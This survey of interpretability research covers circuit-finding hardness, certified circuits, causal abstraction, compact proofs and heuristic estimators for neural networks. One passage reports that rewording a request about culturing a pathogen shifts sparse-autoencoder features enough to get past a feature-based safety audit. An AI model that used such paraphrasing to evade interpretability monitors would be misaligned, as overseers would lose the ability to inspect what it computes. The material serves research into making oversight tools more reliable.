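Checking that a circuit is sufficient for one input is easy, because we only have to run it. Finding such a circuit is hard because there are so many possible circuits. If the circuit must work for all inputs, even checking it is hard, and finding one becomes harder too, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that look right on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

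Finding a sufficient circuit is hard in the worst case even if the network's depth, its numbers of input and output units, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. Under standard assumptions, there is also no fast algorithm that always finds a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of it we choose. The hardness results also apply to algorithms that may fail on a few networks or with a small probability.

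Some questions about circuits are easier to answer. If we suspect only 20 units of providing backup for a behaviour, we can try removing every combination of them, which takes about a million runs for one input. We can also find units that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another just by running the network on both sets.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes very few runs. We put the units in some order and keep two circuits, one inside the other. The larger starts as the whole network, which is sufficient, and the smaller as the empty circuit, which we assume is not. We repeatedly test a circuit halfway between them, which becomes the new larger circuit if it is sufficient and the new smaller one if it is not, until the two differ by a single unit. The larger circuit is then sufficient, and removing that unit breaks it. With 1,000 units, this takes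 about ten tests. But all the other units in the circuit may be unnecessary.

Popular methods for finding circuits remove components one at a time, as long as each removal has little effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods run too fast to solve the hard problems in general but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts.

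Like the hardness results for input features, these theorems concern the worst case. A trained network may have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. For given inputs, many of the problems are in NP, so one could translate them into logic and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

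### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit matches its network over a whole region of inputs. A circuit C of a network f is input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where f_C is the network with everything outside C fixed at constant values, and δ is the largest difference in output we tolerate. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on certain reference inputs stays within δ of the network's, even when the removed components take the values they have on any input in the region.

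The basic algorithm for input-robust circuits drops components one at a time, as the algorithm for minimal sufficient reasons drops features. To test a component, it removes the component from a copy of the circuit and feeds the same input to that copy and the full network. The component stays out if the verifier can prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in the region.

To certify patching robustness, the algorithm gives the full network a separate input from the region and copies the removed components' values from that network.

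The experiments compared this with the same algorithm checking only sampled inputs, using image classifiers that are standard test cases for verifiers. The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets.

| Data | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
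| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. In the patching experiments, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros were patching-robust, as were 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 90 minutes, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

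A circuit certified as robust can still be larger than necessary. In the six-unit network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the circuit, so the algorithm removes only v₆ and stops at five units when one is enough. It gets stuck because sufficient circuits, like high-precision reasons, can stop working when something is added to them. For example, {v₁} is sufficient on its own, but adding v₂ breaks it.

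Hadad and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, adding components never breaks a circuit that is both input-robust and patching-robust, so the algorithm returns a subset-minimal circuit. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and combining values from different inputs must always give values that some single input could produce. The second condition is demanding, and the network that checks pairs violates it. We could take a 1 for income-savings from one applicant, a 1 for income-guarantor from another and a 0 for savings-guarantor from a third. No applicant produces this combination, because anyone with the first two pairs also has the third.

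If adding components never breaks a circuit, one can also search for the smallest circuit. The method looks for blocking sets, which are sets of components from which every sufficient circuit must include at least one, just as a sufficient reason shares a feature with each contrastive one. A solver finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each blocking set found so far. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the verifier confirms that the set is sufficient, it is a smallest circuit. In experiments with blocking sets of up to three components, the method succeeded in some runs.

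### Several correct circuits

Even a perfect search may find more than one answer. In the six-unit network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits output x₂ for every input, and five of these are subset-minimal. One, {v₁}, copies x₂. The other four compute x₂ from x₁ and whether the two inputs differ. If x₁ is the applicant's postcode group and x₂ is income, an auditor who finds {v₁} will report that the network ignores the postcode, while one who finds {v₂, v₄} will report that the network uses it.

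An explanation is identifiable if the evidence we can collect singles it out. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively for explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks.

Requiring the smallest circuit would select {v₁} here, but other networks may have several circuits tied for smallest. Even here, {v₁} probably doesn't describe how the network works, because flipping the output of any one of the six units in the full network flips the final output. The circuit {v₁} identifies a unit that would be enough on its own, but not all the units that influence the result.

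### Can any network implement any algorithm?

We can start with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it, instead of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires the two to behave alike when we make corresponding changes to their intermediate values.

Suppose the algorithm first computes v, which is 1 if the applicant has both income and savings. It approves if v is 1, or if the applicant has a guarantor and at least one of the other two features. If we run it on an applicant with none of the three features but replace v with its value for our applicant, which is 1, the algorithm approves. If the network implements the algorithm, making the same replacement in the part of its hidden values that represents v must also lead it to approve.

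To find that part, researchers use an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns the hidden values into new variables, one or more of which are supposed to represent v. They then change these variables, convert all the variables back into hidden values and let the network finish its computation.

The outcome depends on which maps we allow. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies the three features, and its output unit approves an applicant if their sum exceeds 1.5. This network never computes v, but an arbitrary map can assign the right v to each of the eight applicants' hidden values. If we set v to 1 for an applicant with no features, the map can send this impossible combination to unused hidden values that sum to more than 1.5. It can handle every other replacement in the same way, so the network passes the test.

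This network fails with a linear map. If we copy v from another applicant, each difference in income or savings between the two applicants changes the network's sum by a fixed amount. An income alone must not get an applicant with only a guarantor approved, since v would still be 0, so the amount for income has to be below 0.5. The same holds for savings. Together the two amounts add less than 1, but they would have to raise the sum for an applicant with no features from 0 to above 1.5.

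Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the trick with arbitrary maps works in general. Any network can be mapped to any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main ones are that different inputs never produce the same hidden values and that the hidden values can lead to every possible output. (The network that checks pairs violates the first one, because all its hidden units output 0 for anyone with fewer than two features.)

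One experiment used the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised language models, which can't do this task, matched the algorithm's output under 100% of the interventions. For trained models, the maps needed to reach 100% became simpler during training, so the complexity of the map seems to carry information about the model.

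*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system implements any computation. Philosophers had presumed that stronger conditions, for instance about causes and counterfactuals, would block these arguments. Causal abstraction imposes such conditions, but they don't block the arguments if the maps can be arbitrary.

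### Are linear maps enough?

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem no longer applies if we allow only linear maps. But the test then misses anything a network represents nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. We would therefore need to know how a network stores information before we could choose the right maps for studying it.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything.

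Suppose the model writes "are" when its number signal is above 0, and the signal is −1 for any singular subject. Let the inert unit be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A linear map can combine the signal and the unit into one variable, their sum, which is −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman". If we process a sentence about a man but copy this variable from a sentence about a woman, the sum rises by 6. Mapping the sum back to the signal and the unit splits the increase equally, so the inert unit moves to 0 and the number signal to 2. The model now writes "are", as though gender controlled the verb.

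The researchers found such parasite features in pretrained models with nearly the simplest linear maps, both for agreement between words and for two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, even for linear maps.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further safeguards against maps built to pass the test. Researchers can give each variable of the algorithm its own separate part of the system, check whether the map assumes away real causal influences, and change several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

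### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many regions that some matched by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT model that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing.

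The proposed remedy is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. An explanation is then a surrogate model that answers questions about the network, including what would happen under interventions. Researchers should declare the class of models it is chosen from, such as small circuits, along with the questions it has to answer and the measure of error. They should also report how uncertain the result is and compare it with what the same method finds in a randomised network. When the paper applied such a comparison to classifiers trained on internal values, some discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker.

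This comparison would expose Sutter and colleagues' perfect match for random language models. It doesn't help with the six-unit network, where several circuits would each produce the behaviour alone. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends testing the network further, usually through more targeted interventions. Flipping single units in the full network is such an intervention, and it shows that v₁ isn't the only unit that matters. When the problem is instead that the evidence doesn't distinguish between many possible explanations, the paper recommends restricting the class of explanations, for example by requiring them to be small.

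### The shortest faithful description

One principled way to restrict the class is to ask for the shortest description. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost of describing a model into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

The first part measures complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Since we know the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than trading one part against the other. The limit applies to each component separately. We must be able to reconstruct what a component computes from its explanation, up to an error of ε.

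This prevents the trick with arbitrary maps if we count the map as part of the explanation, because a map that stores the answer for every input has a long description. It also rules out some short explanations that match only the outputs, such as describing the pair-checking network as one that adds.

But Gauderis and colleagues also allow the network to be rewritten before we explain it. Their compressive refinement rearranges a model into simpler parts without changing its function. If only the outputs have to stay the same, it could turn the network that checks pairs into the one that adds, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the rewritten network would no longer describe the original steps. The shortest description also depends on the language we use, and they accept that complexity is relative to the interpreter's goals and abilities. I think a length criterion does restore content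 to claims about a network's algorithm by making them refutable again, though it doesn't guarantee that the shortest account is the true one.

### Explaining a stand-in for the model

Single units in large language models are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers who trace circuits in these models therefore often replace parts of the model with networks that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's output vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active, and reconstructs the vector from them. A transcoder also uses a sparse list of features, but it approximates the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons from that perceptron's input. Researchers then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

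*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. A safety auditor who reads the features for a request about culturing a pathogen would block the request. After a small change in wording, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features before and after a text is reworded. The index is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or about 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

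| Model | Replacement | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
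| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

This means the lists shared roughly 11 to 18 of their 20 features after one synonym was swapped in, and 5 to 14 after a full paraphrase. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's lists shared only about two features after a full paraphrase. The researchers tried only some rewordings, so others could change the features even more.

Stable features alone wouldn't make a replacement faithful, because one that always shows the same features would be perfectly stable. Ladner and Althoff therefore also define when a replacement matches the model. For a set 𝓗 of possible inputs to the replacement, it is δ-equivalent to the model if, for every H in 𝓗,

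‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder, or
‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A verifier proves an upper bound on this difference, and attacks that search for cases where it is large give a lower bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the rise in the upper bound wasn't only due to imprecise verification.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify lowered the certified limit on the difference by about 90%. The new autoencoder had about 14 active features on average, 81% fewer than before. But the verifier could guarantee that a feature would stay active when the text was reworded for only two or three of the top 20 features.

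It is unclear how much of this instability comes from the autoencoder. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changes for 21% of the one-synonym substitutions, and if the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change with it. Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the low number to the model's own fragility, now that the autoencoder tracks the model more closely. That fragility can't fully explain the instability in cases where the prediction stays the same, although the model may compute those predictions differently too. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because the certified set includes points between the reworded sentences that may not correspond to any text.

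Verifiers can't yet follow a set of rewordings through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set for each layer from the values they observed there. The guarantee may also, therefore, not cover a rewording they didn't try.

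## Can an explanation be measured by how well it bounds or estimates behaviour?

Someone who labels a network's features by reading texts has to judge whether the labels fit. Two other tests replace this judgement with a score for how much an explanation helps a computer prove or estimate something about the network's behaviour.

Suppose a bank records 30 yes/no features and wants to approve applicants who have at least 16 of them. Its network adds up the features, each with a weight of 1, and approves if the sum exceeds 15.5. We could prove that the network always follows the bank's rule by running it on all 2³⁰ possible applicants, about a billion. But if we know that the weights are equal, only the number of features an applicant has matters, so we need to check only 31 cases, from 0 to 30.

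Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this saving to test understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their proofs consists of a program and a mathematical argument that, for any network of a given design, the program's output never exceeds the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. They score a proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy.

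Without understanding a network, we can prove that its accuracy is at least 0%, or prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input. The first proof is trivial, and the second, called brute force, is very long. A good explanation should lead to a proof that is much shorter than brute force and gives a bound that is almost as tight. If the explanation leaves something out, the bound gets looser, because we have to assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values possible, whereas circuit researchers use zeros or averages.

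### Transformers that find a maximum

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, which computes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers first worked out the mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. For the sequence (12, 47, 50, 30), 50 gets about 40 times the weight of 47, so the network outputs 50. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

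Brute force tries all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. A second proof uses the fact that the head computes an average. Call a sequence pure if it contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. From the numbers in (12, 47, 50, 30), we can make pure sequences with the same largest and last number, such as (12, 12, 50, 30) and (47, 47, 50, 30). Roughly speaking, if the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, since a mixture of 12 and 47 gives a result in between. If we also assume the worst possible order of the numbers, fewer than 200,000 cases remain. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64.

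Another 100 strategies are sub-cubic, so they can't check every combination of three numbers and rely on more of the mechanism instead. For example, attention rises steadily with the size of a number and depends little on the last number in the sequence, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
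| Cubic | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on the direct path | 0.0003% | about 2 million |

The averaging trick helps when a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. Suppose the first part is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2. The second part averages 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and is always within 1 of its average for that y. The sum is then never below 9. Adding the lowest value of each part, 0 and −1, only shows that the sum is at least −1, because it combines two values that can't occur at the same y. The trick moves the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then always 10, what remains of the second part is at least −1, and the bound rises to 9. This works because we know that the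 second part depends mostly on y.

Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting the numbers one would still have to find by observation to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions hold. This count falls from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. They also compared networks using proofs of the same type and length. The sub-cubic proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for networks that this explanation described more faithfully.

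*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test applies to causal explanations of a network's mechanism however they were found. So far it has favoured explanations that researchers already had. Gross and colleagues write that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. They could not shorten the part about copying, and they attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies. They checked their technique on 604 further models that read sequences of other lengths, but all were transformers of the same simple kind, without the multilayer perceptrons that larger ones contain.

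### Why small errors add up

Training wouldn't give the bank's network weights of exactly 1. Suppose we know only that each weight is between 0.92 and 1.08. For an applicant with 15 features, the sum could be as high as 16.2, which would wrongly lead to approval. For one with 16 features, it could be as low as 14.72, which would wrongly lead to rejection. We can still prove that the network is right about everyone else, but these two groups contain 28% of all possible applicants, so the bound falls to 72%.

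The true accuracy is probably far higher. If the deviations are unrelated and spread evenly over the range, they mostly cancel. The chance of a wrong decision for someone with 15 or 16 features is then about 0.3%, which gives an estimated accuracy of about 99.9%. A proof can't use this assumption, because the weights might be arranged so that the deviations don't cancel.

The problem grows when errors pass through several steps. The attention scores in the transformers come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues found that a very simple matrix approximates the product well. But when they approximated each factor separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build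 up in a network.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, funded this work but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, and that it is hard to prove that no pattern exists. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else. The center prefers to assume there is no pattern until someone points one out. It reports that an estimate made on this assumption, based loosely on the cubic proof, came much closer to the true accuracy of the maximum-finding transformers than the proven bounds did.

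### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a general form for such estimates. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. If no argument connects two events A and B, it uses

P(A and B) ≈ P(A)·P(B).

Their opening example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. We can improve this guess by noting that if x is prime, x + 2 is almost always odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections combined raise the estimate by about 30%. The same first guess is useless for pairs that differ by 1, since one of the two numbers is always even.

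A Boolean circuit shows how this works for a computation. The bank's two-out-of-three rule approves an applicant who has

(income AND savings) OR (guarantor AND (income OR savings)).

If all eight inputs are equally likely, we can estimate the approval rate by treating the inputs to every gate as independent.

1. Income AND savings is true with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. Income OR savings is true with probability 3/4, so the second bracket is true with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
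3. The final OR is false only if both brackets are false, which gives an approval rate of 1 − (3/4 × 5/8) = 17/32, or about 0.53.

The true rate is 1/2. Both brackets are true only when an applicant has all three features, which has probability 1/8, whereas assuming independence gives 3/32. Accounting for this changes the estimate to 1/4 + 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/2. The error can be much larger. In a three-input circuit from Christiano and colleagues, the simple method gives 30/64 but the true probability is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input.

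The estimate also depends on how a network computes the function. The network that checks pairs has three units, each of which outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If we presume they are independent, the probability that at least one outputs 1 is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.58.

Now suppose somebody points out that any two of these units both output 1 with probability 1/8, not 1/16. We still need a guess for all three at once. One option is to assume that the units are related only in pairs. In mathematical terms, we use their means and covariances, and set the third-order cumulant, which measures any further three-way relation, to zero. A covariance is the probability of both minus the product of the separate probabilities, here 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. The guess for all three is

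(1/4)³ + 3 × (1/4) × (1/16) = 1/16,

and the approval rate becomes 3/4 − 3/8 + 1/16, or about 0.44. The correct probability for all three units is 1/8, which brings the rate to exactly 1/2.

### What a heuristic estimator has to satisfy

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
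- If an argument contains a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it.
- It treats quantities as independent if no argument relates them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. For instance, taking the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds fails when A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can't prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations must occur, but the midpoint for each is 1/2, so the estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

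Tracking cumulants, as we did for the pairs, has a different flaw, which is that it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely events happens. Each pair of events then has covariance −1/9, and the formula estimates the probability that all three happen as (1/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (1/9) = −2/27. Christiano and colleagues report that their own estimator for circuits often outputs probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1.

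They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses the arguments can therefore make the estimate misleading, even if every argument is correct.

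The same reasoning also assigns probability 1 to the false claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The calculation treats possible solutions as unrelated, but every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The probability accounts only for solutions being absent by chance, not for the possibility that somebody will find such a connection.

### Errors that cannot be predicted

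A Bayesian reasoner can't expect to revise an estimate upwards, since they would already have raised it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, try to make this a requirement for heuristic estimators. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. For any smaller set Π′ contained in Π, they want

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

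In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator assigns each digit its average value of 4.5, so its estimate of Y is 90. Calculating the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty calculations the estimate is 78. Before the first calculation, the estimator's estimate of its own next estimate should be 90. A related condition requires the estimator to also estimate that its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities.

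The equation has two problems. An estimator could satisfy it by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without being any better at estimating. The equation also involves the estimator's own program, so it doesn't help determine what the estimator should output for simple quantities.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't refer to the estimator's opinion of itself. Given a probability distribution over expressions Y and a simple predictor X, the error should satisfy

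E[ (Y − estimate of Y)·X ] = 0.

They prove that computing a linear estimator with this property is #P-hard for the average product of correlated normal variables. They also found an estimator for the permanent that passes the test for three predictors. The permanent is a number computed from a matrix much like the determinant, but with only plus signs. The estimator sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to work and leave open how to formalise the principle.

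### Surprise accounting

An estimator can show what follows from an explanation, but we also need a way to compare explanations. The Alignment Research Center's method, surprise accounting, adds two costs:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An explanation can be assessed by two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, which counts the things that happened to fit for no apparent reason. The second is the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation, which is low if the explanation makes the behaviour likely.

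The center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It feeds the same eight inputs into two halves and combines their outputs with a final OR gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own cost | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
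| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false. An OR gate is true for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it takes one bit of explanation and leaves 256·log₂(4/3) bits of surprise. The last row shows that one half computes the opposite of the other, so one of them must be true and no surprise remains.

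This resembles Gauderis and colleagues' sum of an explanation's length and its corrections. By this measure, a table of memorised facts is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises if no other explanation has a lower total. But the count depends on which alternatives we imagine. If we count one bit for the final gate, we assume that it could equally well have been an AND.

### Estimating the output of random networks

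These ideas led to a practical algorithm, presented in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Given a multilayer perceptron with random weights, the algorithm uses those weights to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The usual method averages the network's output on N random inputs, which gives a squared error proportional to 1/N.

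We can calculate a single unit's average output without sampling. Suppose a ReLU unit has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Its weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In the next layer, the weighted sums are not exactly normal, because their inputs are ReLU outputs, which aren't normal. But if the layer is wide, each sum has many weakly related terms and is close to normal, so a normal approximation with a few corrections is enough.

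The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works as follows.

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track. The first order contains the means and the second contains the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how a distribution differs from a normal one.
2. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
3. At each layer of weights, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous outputs.
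4. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that fits well where the unit's input usually falls. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the output layer, and return the means.

This basic version isn't accurate enough. As the network gets wider, the covariance between two units shrinks, but a unit's variance doesn't. The full algorithm therefore separately handles terms in which the same unit appears more than once, and for odd K it also tracks a summary of the next order. When Wu and colleagues left out these two adjustments, the error no longer fell with width.

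With them, the squared error falls like 1/nᴷ for a network of width n. Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. They assume polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε.

The tests used ReLU networks of up to 256 units per layer, with about 17 billion samples per network to find the correct answer. At width 256, the fastest versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The current programs spend most of their running time on minor steps that add little to the count.

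The advantage is largest for rare events. In one test with four hidden layers, the final units output 1 only if their input exceeded 3. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling could cover only 5,695 inputs, too few to be much use for estimating an event with a probability of one in 500,000. The algorithm's typical error for such events was below 30%. This matters for safety because a model's most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to show up in testing.

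### Trained networks

The guarantee covers only networks at initialisation, when their weights are still random. Training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates have no guarantee for partly trained networks. They describe earlier work in which Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small models, for instance on handwritten digits, by tracking only means and covariances.

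There is little evidence from trained networks. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reported progress in 2025 on trained networks with two layers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate. It calls good toy examples a potential "huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". ARC's public contest to improve its algorithms also concerns random networks.

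### Can structure always match sampling?

The center nevertheless conjectures that its approach works in general. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's squared error should be at most

ε² × (variance of the network's output).

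If an explanation were judged only by how well it bounds or estimates behaviour, it could succeed trivially by containing the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore gives the network a second input, which selects a question, and requires a single explanation to be accurate on average over random questions.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the center can't define precisely. The main idea is that the estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 30 yes/no inputs and we have reason to expect an average output of 0. We try 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, because it would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs tested. To reach 1, it would need an argument for why the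 output is always 1.

Such a cautious method should keep up with sampling because a gap that sampling can detect should have a cause that an explanation can point out. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, and its output looks balanced but is 1 only 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A gap this large would not arise by chance over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so it must have a cause. Some gates may share inputs, which the explanation can point out. Or only ten inputs may matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then name the ten inputs, and the estimator can try all the combinations.

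Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to how training or some other process selected the weights. This conjecture, which they call bold, would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without letting them play.

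There are serious reasons to doubt the conjecture. So far, the approach has succeeded only in cases such as random networks, where assuming no further structure is nearly correct. Even there, nobody knows whether it can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is tiny. The argument that every deviation has a cause is an intuition about circuits and mathematics, and the cause can be hard to find, as the example of a³ + b³ = c³ shows. Because "mechanistic" still has no definition, it is also unclear what would refute the conjecture.

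The computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether a network with surprising behaviour must have an explanation that can be checked efficiently. Such an explanation might exist but be impossible to find in practice. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would not help to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's answer is to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. A second version of the conjecture requires that finding the explanation take about as long as training the network.

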